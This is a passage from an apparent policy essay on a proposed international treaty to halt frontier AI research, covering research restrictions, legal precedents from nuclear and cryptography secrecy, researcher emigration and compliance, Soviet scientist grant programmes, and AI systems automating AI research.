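- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs
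- ways to spread training over many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored data centres, and methods designed to get around the treaty's limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chip research protect the treaty's limits on hardware. More efficient chips, for example, do the same work with less electricity, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide. The restriction on training methods addresses progress that needs no extra hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress, and Gundlach's extrapolation to larger models implies a much bigger reduction. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting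 research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computation would fail without it.

The treaty's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but the country where it took place would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop. The division could revise the classifications as the field changed, and researchers could ask it how their own projects were classified. Article VIII does not assign any of its four categories to either class, so a chip designer could not tell from the treaty whether their research would be controlled or prohibited.

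Countries also could not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools or chips. The list is long because a project can span several countries, and each government could otherwise claim the research happened elsewhere. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The bar on teaching is the hardest to apply. A machine learning course consists largely of training methods that were once improvements of the prohibited kind, and the article does not settle whether a professor could still teach the old ones.

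Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. These runs would need permission, and inspectors would check that they used only methods on the list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. The list is much easier to enforce than the research ban itself, because inspectors only have to recognise a method, not judge how dangerous it is. However, harmless improvements would have to wait for official approval. Runs below 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week, would need no permission, so the list would not affect most small experiments.

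Countries could start by controlling publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In 2014, for example, the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and other viruses more dangerous, and resumed funding them in 2017. But private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so withdrawing public grants would affect universities much more than the leading laboratories.

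### Three projects near the boundary

Suppose a researcher finds an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that gets the same result with 5 percent less computation. The wording of Article VIII seems to allow this because the saving is not dramatic. But the notes to the article say, with good reason, that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. If such savings combine, 22 of them would cut the computation needed to about a third, which is a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Permitting every small improvement would therefore eventually permit a large one, but banning them all would cover a lot of ordinary work in mathematics and engineering, most of which would turn out not to matter.

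A model that finds tumours in medical scans is an easier case, because the article lists medical diagnosis as a permitted application. The team would need permission only if its training run was large. The case is harder if the team invents a new kind of network to read the scans. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation, so an official at the time could reasonably have treated it as research on one application. The exemption covers only work that does not advance general abilities, and a team may not know whether its idea does until someone else tries it on another problem.

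Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, is an even harder case. A team trying to detect deception might discover that a third of a model's layers do almost nothing, and that leaving them out makes training faster. Although the team's purpose is safety, Article VIII restricts research based on its effects and has no exemption for safety work. A complete ban would also be self-defeating, because one of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years. The sensible answer is probably to treat interpretability as controlled research, so that the team could continue under review and report the faster training method confidentially instead of publishing it.

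### Secret from the moment of creation

Nuclear physicists began to keep secrets before any law required it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940 so that Nazi Germany could not use them. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding one result may have set the German project back considerably. But the Soviet physicist Flyorov inferred from the lack of publications that the Americans had a secret project.

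The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this secrecy compulsory. Information normally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Act, "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" is secret automatically, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Someone without a security clearance who works out a bomb design from library books therefore may not share it.

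Only one court has considered this rule directly, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal judge to stop publication, and the judge agreed, reasoning that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. About six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

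Mark and Scher suggest that the Act may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine states have them and no terrorist group is known to. This is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that the design was the easier part. Using a training method requires only chips, which many companies already own, so controls on AI would have to rely more on secrecy.

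The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower, because it takes effect only when somebody applies for a patent. If an agency believes that a patent would endanger national security, it can have the patent office impose a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and can be imprisoned for up to two years for publishing, disclosing or sometimes using the invention, but can claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time in recent years, and Scher and colleagues note that hundreds have covered cryptography over the decades. The Act would not apply to an AI company that keeps its methods as trade secrets, or to a student who posts an idea online.

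### Cryptography as a munition

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a closer precedent for AI than bombs, because its dangerous products are mathematics and software that anyone with a computer can use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did most of the serious American work in secret until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish their own.

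Officials first tried to use existing laws to restrict research on codes. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main society of electrical engineers that presenting papers on the subject might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued that the agency should read papers before publication. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary version, over Davida's objection. Some researchers sent in their papers, but the agency could only ask for changes, and open research kept growing.

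Export rules lasted longer. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a weapon, and Americans needed a licence to send it abroad. In one case it allowed the export of a book containing printed source code but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. A foreign programmer could type in the code from the book, so the rule did little to stop the mathematics from spreading abroad. It had more effect on ordinary American products, which companies sold abroad in versions with deliberately weakened encryption.

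Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student in California, he had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. A federal court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. In 1999 an appeal court also ruled for Bernstein, by two judges to one, but its reasoning covered source code, which people can read, and not the version that only machines use. The appeal court set that ruling aside so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the case ended without a final answer. Mark and Scher point out that other courts therefore don't have to follow the rulings in Bernstein's favour.

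### The cryptography findings of 2026

The same agency returned to the problem in 2026, when AI models became good enough to look for new ways to break codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the main encryption systems but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research.

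It isn't clear whether every company agreed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they defended continued testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

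Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the same distinction. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies, but objects to slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

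The argument for continued testing is strong where defenders can fix what researchers find. Replacement standards designed to resist quantum computers already exist, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027. A discovery that makes AI training cheaper has no equivalent repair, so the argument applies less easily there. The point about containment still applies, but it depends on how a rival would get the knowledge. If China would soon find the weaknesses by itself, an American pause mostly delays defenders, whereas a pause would reduce what China could take if it had to steal the knowledge.

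Keeping methods for breaking encryption secret could be useful long after everyone has changed systems. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. A message intercepted in 2026 would still be vulnerable if a method for breaking its encryption appeared in 2030.

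Outside experts can also review a paper without government involvement. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of findings, about the mathematics behind some of the replacement standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before Anthropic published. The reviewers then found no practical way to break the standards in use. The review gave readers an expert assessment along with the result, but it did not stay confidential for long.

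A request from the NSA is legally weaker than an order, but a company waiting to release a model may find it hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the agency quietly reviews unreleased models and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, but a judge can apply that rule only if someone sues.

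### Whether American courts would accept a ban

An official order to keep research secret would be subject to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher argue that a university researcher's paper on AI is protected speech because courts have long protected academic freedom. Training algorithms are probably protected too, because people write, read and discuss them, but model weights probably are not, since they are instructions for a machine. Research inside a company may get weaker protection than university research, which would help a government concerned mainly with the leading laboratories.

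Classifying the research and enforcing the classification would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Classification alone is not a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers, a government study of the Vietnam War, were already classified when The New York Times obtained them in 1971. The restraint began only when the government went to court to stop the newspaper from printing them, in a case the newspaper won.

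To justify a restraint, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. A general appeal to national security is not enough. This wording comes from an opinion in the Pentagon Papers case that only two of the nine justices signed, so it is less settled than a majority ruling would be. But the judge in the *Progressive* case applied it, and Mark and Scher treat it as the test for restraining publication of AI research.

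Scher and colleagues doubt that the 1979 ruling could justify blocking the publication of AI research. The judge knew what nuclear weapons had done, but in 2025 nobody could point to comparable destruction by AI. There is no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the doubt is a significant concession from someone who wants research restrictions to work.

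Mark and Scher think a carefully written law might still survive a court challenge. Congress would have to pass it, because agencies' existing powers probably do not extend that far. The law would need to define the restricted research narrowly and set out the evidence that publishing it would do serious harm. A government could instead control the release of models, through an approval system with clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. Courts are more willing to accept such systems and have often upheld rules about what software does.

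For model releases, Mark and Scher also rely on a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. A human rights group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to organisations that the US government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that either organisation was about to attack. If courts accept a future danger as a reason to restrict teaching, they might accept one as a reason to restrict an AI model. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

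The best reply is that *Holder* concerned help given directly to particular terrorist groups, and the Court left people free to speak independently. A researcher who posts a paper for everyone is much more like an independent speaker. A paper on optimisers also harms nobody until other people build a model with it, and the government could stop them by controlling chips and training runs. A judge would ask why the government needed to censor the paper as well. Scher and colleagues would answer that better methods eventually defeat the controls on chips. That is a reasonable argument about policy, but the damage it describes would build up over several years, and the test requires immediate damage.

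A ban on general research into training methods would therefore probably fail if it covered publication and teaching. A ban on running certain experiments has a better chance, because an experiment is more like conduct than speech, and American law already restricts experiments with dangerous pathogens. An order to withhold a specific recipe is also easier to defend. A working attack on bank encryption would come much closer to meeting the test than a better optimiser. Even then, a publisher's lawyer could quote the NSA and two other government offices, which said in December that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

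### Outside the United States

Legal protections for research and publication differ in other countries. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows limits that are necessary for national security, and the European Court of Human Rights has said that prior restraints are not forbidden but need very careful scrutiny. Germany's constitution separately protects research and teaching, so a German court might be less willing than an American one to uphold a ban on experiments. China's constitution also mentions freedom of research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it.

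In 2011, two laboratories made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked both to leave details out of their papers, then changed its mind a few months later. The Dutch government told one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to a foreign journal. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

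These differences would matter to a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Signing it would not free the United States from the First Amendment, because American courts do not let a treaty override constitutional rights. China could forbid its researchers to publish or teach a new training method as soon as the treaty took effect, but an American professor could challenge the same ban in court and might win. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask, before signing, whether the United States could enforce the ban.

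## How specialists respond: compliance, emigration and paid redirection

Even a ban that survived every court challenge would work only if researchers obeyed it. If work on training methods became illegal, a researcher in London could comply, perhaps by moving to a permitted project such as a medical model, but could also leave for a country without a ban or continue in secret with a few rented chips. People under milder controls, such as vetting, have the same options, though they can usually comply without giving up their field.

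### How many would obey a ban

Scher expects that making frontier research a crime under the draft treaty would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls this an informal estimate and "speculative", and it isn't based on a survey or a model. Scher reasons that people and companies usually obey the law, partly because they fear getting caught. Scher also expects that banned research would carry a stigma and that investors would withdraw their money.

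The point about investors is the most convincing. A large company can't easily hide a frontier training run from its staff, shareholders and electricity supplier, so most of the work would stop when the companies stopped paying for it, whatever individual researchers thought of the ban.

If the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies are a fair measure of current effort, 1 to 10 percent of that effort equals 50 to 500 people working full time. DeepSeek's main papers have 356 authors, fewer than the upper figure. In one laboratory with plenty of chips, 500 people could do serious work, but they would achieve much less hiding in small groups.

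Progress might also fall by less than effort does, because researchers at competing companies often duplicate each other's work. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year. If the speed of progress were proportional to effort, the next threefold improvement would take 10 years at 10 percent of current effort and 100 years at 1 percent. If speed were proportional to the square root of effort, the same improvement would take about 3 years at 10 percent and 10 years at 1 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

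Scher, whose estimate depends on credible enforcement, cites a 2013 review of deterrence research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Nagin concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people much more reliably than a harsher punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little. Suppose one law imprisons half of all offenders for two years, and another imprisons one in twenty for twenty years. Both impose an average of one year per offence, but Nagin's conclusion suggests that the first would prevent more crime.

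A government could therefore deter a company much more easily than a lone researcher. Inspectors know where the large laboratories are, but someone testing ideas on eight chips has little chance of getting caught, however severe the penalty. Most deterrence research concerns ordinary crimes, which people often commit on impulse. AI researchers plan ahead and have well-paid careers to lose, so a modest risk of getting caught might deter them more than it deters a burglar. It might not deter someone who believes the banned research would save lives.

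### The first gene-edited babies

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes had been edited when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two others of illegal medical practice in December 2019, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). He Jiankui, who pleaded guilty, received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

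More than seven years after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited children, he was still the only researcher known to have edited human embryos and implanted them (McCarthy, 2026, *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*). This is consistent with deterrence, but few scientists had wanted to do the experiment. It was medically risky, most of the field condemned it, and it offered little profit, whereas a better way to train AI models could be worth billions. The experiment was also hard to keep secret because it produced children, while a new training method can stay on a private computer.

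It is also unclear whether a precise law would have prevented the first experiment. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime only after the trial, so the court had to rely on the rules about medical practice.

In January 2026, after serving time in prison, He Jiankui was living in a government-backed research park near Beijing and editing genes again, though only in mice, according to a New York Times interview relayed by Vesti.bg. The authorities had taken away his passport, but a government-funded medical academy had reportedly offered him a job. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, said that China evidently saw him as a potential asset. A government might also treat a talented AI researcher who broke a treaty as an asset, and researchers who expected this would have less reason to obey.

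Others may also take up the work where the law seems more favourable. He Jiankui's former wife, the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie, plans to start an American company that would legally edit embryos to prevent inherited diseases, according to Dir.bg. Her previous company lasted four months before its founders fell out.

Enforcement may also be weaker against prominent scientists. McCarthy's article is mainly about a girl who died after a different, permitted kind of gene editing at a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiaotong University. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment was "definitely related" to her death, but the penalties were minor and the institutions did not make the death public. He Jiankui, by contrast, was a little-known academic at a new university. If governments enforced an AI ban as unevenly, they might punish students but overlook violations at the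 country's most valuable laboratory.

### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2018

The best-studied case of specialists leaving because of security measures followed the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, and some of the cases collapsed, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

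*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured departures by searching a database of more than 200 million scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who first published at an American institution and later at a foreign one. It found 19,955 such moves between 2010 and 2021, with the yearly number rising from 900 to 2,621. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began. Of those who left in 2010, 48 percent went to mainland China or Hong Kong, and by 2021 the share going to China had reached 67 percent.

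The initiative probably caused some of this increase, but the study can't show how much. Departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering more money and prestige, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of the data. Counts also vary between databases. The figures from Xie and colleagues imply that about 1,750 scientists moved from the United States to China in 2021. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that a separate study of 1.2 million scholars found only 1,409 ethnically Chinese scientists returning from all foreign countries in 2022, up from 31 in 2004. Both studies found a large rise, but neither gives a reliable total.

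Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the country, and 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Such answers are a poor guide to how many people will leave. In a March 2025 *Nature* poll, cited in RIETI's *China in Transition*, about 75 percent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving, but far fewer than three quarters of American scientists have left since then.

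People who stay may still work less effectively. In the survey, 45 percent of scientists with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of that group feared legal trouble over paperwork mistakes. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. After these began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. The study included interviews with 12 scientists, two of whom had lost their funding for several years.

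When researchers do less, it hurts a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, even if nobody emigrates. A government trying to prevent dangerous AI might want researchers to do less, but a measure like the China Initiative would be a bad way to get that. It frightened people because of their background or contacts, so it discouraged harmless research along with any dangerous work.

### AI researchers who stayed

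The closest data on AI specialists show much less emigration. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts from a random sample of papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

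A sample of 100 is small, so the true share leaving for China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. But the result is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90 percent of Chinese students who came for doctorates stayed long term. AI researchers may have had less reason to leave than other scientists, since 41 of the 87 worked for companies, which pay well and don't usually depend on federal grants.

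Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a better guide to how many people leave the United States than the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek, because it started with people in the United States and not with a Chinese company's staff. The Hoover finding seems to conflict with theirs: Johnston and Zegart found that most of the 13 DeepSeek authors who had spent at least five years in the United States returned to China.

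A country can lose important specialists even when the rate of departure is low. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

The United States may be losing more researchers before they ever arrive. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, the share of sampled authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. The share working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of the best Chinese researchers are staying at home. They can't attribute this to American restrictions alone, because Chinese laboratories had also become much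 better places to work.

Visa problems may keep some researchers in the United States. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many Chinese researchers are afraid to travel abroad in case American officials refuse to let them back in. But a new graduate in Beijing who hears about this has a reason not to come to the United States.

### When companies move the jobs

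A company that can't bring a specialist into the country may hire that person abroad. In 2004, the US government cut the supply of H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) found that American multinationals that had relied heavily on these visas then increased employment at their foreign offices by 27 percent more than those that had not.

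The two groups might have grown differently anyway, so Glennon used a second test. In 2007 and 2008, applications far exceeded the number of visas, and the government allocated the visas by lottery. Chance therefore decided which companies received fewer visas than they sought, and those companies expanded more abroad. Glennon estimates that each unfilled position led to about 0.3 additional foreign jobs. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out offices in new countries and companies founded after the restrictions. The growth was concentrated in Canada, India and China, and research-intensive companies responded most strongly.

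The lottery makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the China Initiative studies. The finding probably applies to restrictions on foreign staff at AI laboratories, because they do a great deal of research and employ many foreigners. If an American laboratory couldn't hire a researcher in San Francisco, it might hire them in Toronto. The United States would lose some control over the researcher's work, but they would still work for an American company. Hiring them in Beijing would be worse for a government worried about China.

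Glennon's results are less useful for predicting how companies would respond to an international halt. If Canada had joined, a banned project would still be banned after moving to Toronto. A company could move the project to a country outside the agreement, but it would need large numbers of chips there, which most of the companies in Glennon's study did not need.

### Leaving a country that has joined a halt

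If the countries in an agreement had 20,000 researchers who could contribute to frontier AI, and 2 percent of them moved to a country that hadn't joined, that country would gain 400 researchers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that even a few such moves could give a non-member disproportionate ability in AI.

Emigration could also weaken the agreement itself. Members would have to spend more on monitoring the host country, which would make joining less attractive to others. Better methods developed there would reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. A member that thought the project might succeed could then leave the agreement and start racing too. The researchers who moved would probably be those least worried about the danger, so the new laboratory might be less careful than the ones that had closed.

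The team's main answer is to control hardware. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop selling advanced chips to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The team thinks a country short of chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. That seems reasonable for a country with few chips, but a rich country could buy tens of thousands before the agreement began. The team therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of chips joins.

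Member countries would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. This would seriously threaten someone who wanted to visit parents in a member country, but would matter less to someone who had moved permanently with their family, unless the new country agreed to extradite them.

The migration data are somewhat reassuring. Ten of the 13 people who left American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample went to China. If both countries joined a halt, moving between them would no longer let anyone continue the banned work. But these researchers could do frontier work in several countries. After a halt, a non-member might be the only country where that work could continue, which would make it unusually attractive to anyone determined to pursue it.

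### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

Governments have also paid specialists to discourage them from leaving. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western officials feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and many scientists could no longer support their families.

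The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States established the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in 1992. It gave scientists with weapons experience grants for civilian projects they proposed. According to ISTC, it operated in Moscow from March 1994 until it moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. By 2012 it had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is about $11,600 per participant over 18 years, although some of the money paid for equipment and other costs.

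The grants did not always take scientists away from weapons work. The National Academies recount that a 1995 American audit was generally favourable but noted that most recipients still worked at weapons institutes and that the grants often covered only part of their time. Recipients could therefore have continued developing weapons during the rest of it. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that supporting these institutes had probably undone any good the centre achieved. The centre's head, Adriaan van der Meer, credited it with helping to create a civilian research community almost from scratch.

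In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner describes a more basic problem: the centre and similar American programmes found it easier to count scientists taking part in projects than to create lasting civilian jobs. They reported "engaging" tens of thousands of people but never created more than a few thousand jobs. They also tended to fund younger scientists who expected to keep their posts in Russia, instead of older ones who had lost their income and might have been more tempted to leave.

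Some of the money went to people with no weapons skills. American auditors examined 97 projects in a sister programme run by the Energy Department and found that more than half of the roughly 6,500 scientists involved did not claim any weapons experience, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). The department agreed that it needed better records but rejected the auditors' call to reconsider whether the programme was necessary.

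Schweitzer (2000) reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000. Tens of thousands had left their laboratories, but they had become traders and handymen in Russian cities. The grants may have helped, or most of these scientists may never have wanted to work for a hostile state. Knowledge could also leak without anyone emigrating. In 1998 Russia closed a programme in St Petersburg that had been training Iranian students, and Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that other cases suggested a continuing risk.

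*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether the grants worked. It surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12 percent of those who had received Western grants would consider it, against 25 percent of those who had not. If the grants caused this whole difference, and it held for all 74,000 participants, the grant-making centre spent roughly $90,000 for each scientist it dissuaded from considering such a move.

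That calculation probably overstates the effect of the grants. Scientists who won Western grants may already have been more successful or had more foreign friends, either of which could make Iran less appealing. The survey measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. The programme behind the centre paid for the study. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out many of the people who worried Western governments most.

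Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go, so Western grants may have worked partly through foreign contacts or better prospects, not just income. Most respondents also approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Specialists may accept restrictions more readily if they agree that the work is dangerous, but many AI researchers might not agree.

### Whether grants could compete with AI salaries

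Leading AI researchers earn far more than the centre could have paid anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The same year, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

Paying each of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1.5 million a year would cost $7.5 billion a year. That is nearly nine times what the centre spent on projects in 18 years, but a coalition that included the United States and China could still afford it.

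Governments probably wouldn't need to match current salaries for frontier AI researchers. Companies pay that much because a better model could bring in enormous revenue, and they would have little reason to continue if a halt made it illegal to build one. A researcher who lost a frontier job would compare a grant with other legal work. Most could find a good job in software without help, whereas a Soviet bomb designer might have ended up repairing houses.

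Grants would matter most for the few people a non-member country badly wanted to hire. Paying 150 of them $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year. A rich government could still offer one of them $100 million, but the grants would make it more expensive to hire a whole team. The MIRI team proposes funded placements in safer research partly for this reason.

Money might also influence AI researchers less than it influenced Soviet scientists, many of whom needed it to feed their families. A researcher with several million dollars in savings can afford to refuse both a grant and a foreign offer, and may care more about interesting problems, talented colleagues and access to large computers. A scheme that offered supervised computing time for medical research might therefore keep more people than one that offered larger grants but no worthwhile work, although inspectors would have to check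 that recipients weren't also continuing their old research.

Officials could at least identify the right people more easily than in the Soviet programmes. AI companies publish long lists of contributors, and experienced colleagues could say who did the important work. But once a place on the list was worth millions of dollars, companies and researchers would have a strong incentive to add names. Announcing the scheme years in advance could even encourage people to enter frontier research so they could be paid to leave it.

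A government that only wants to keep know-how from a rival has the simpler option of offering researchers stable visas, since its own laboratories already pay them to stay. High pay is probably one reason 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were still at American institutions. Stable visas would cost the government much less than matching a foreign offer, and would also help attract the graduates who now stay in China.

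## What changes when AI systems do the research

Visas, grants and travel permits influence only people, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the research at the leading companies. This weakens the premise that nobody can obtain a specialist's skill without the specialist. Models now perform some tasks that used to require years of practice, and anyone who has a model's file can copy it.

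### How much of the research AI systems do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models usually matched or beat these people at coding and optimisation. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeeded about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure on METR's earlier tasks was about an hour.

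Models do less well on the jobs researchers actually give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. But the comparison may understate the agents' abilities, because researchers probably give them harder jobs as they improve.

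In June 2026, OpenAI's agents still worked fewer hours than its researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by a person, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7. Hours are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend a day on an experiment that produces no new knowledge.

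Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

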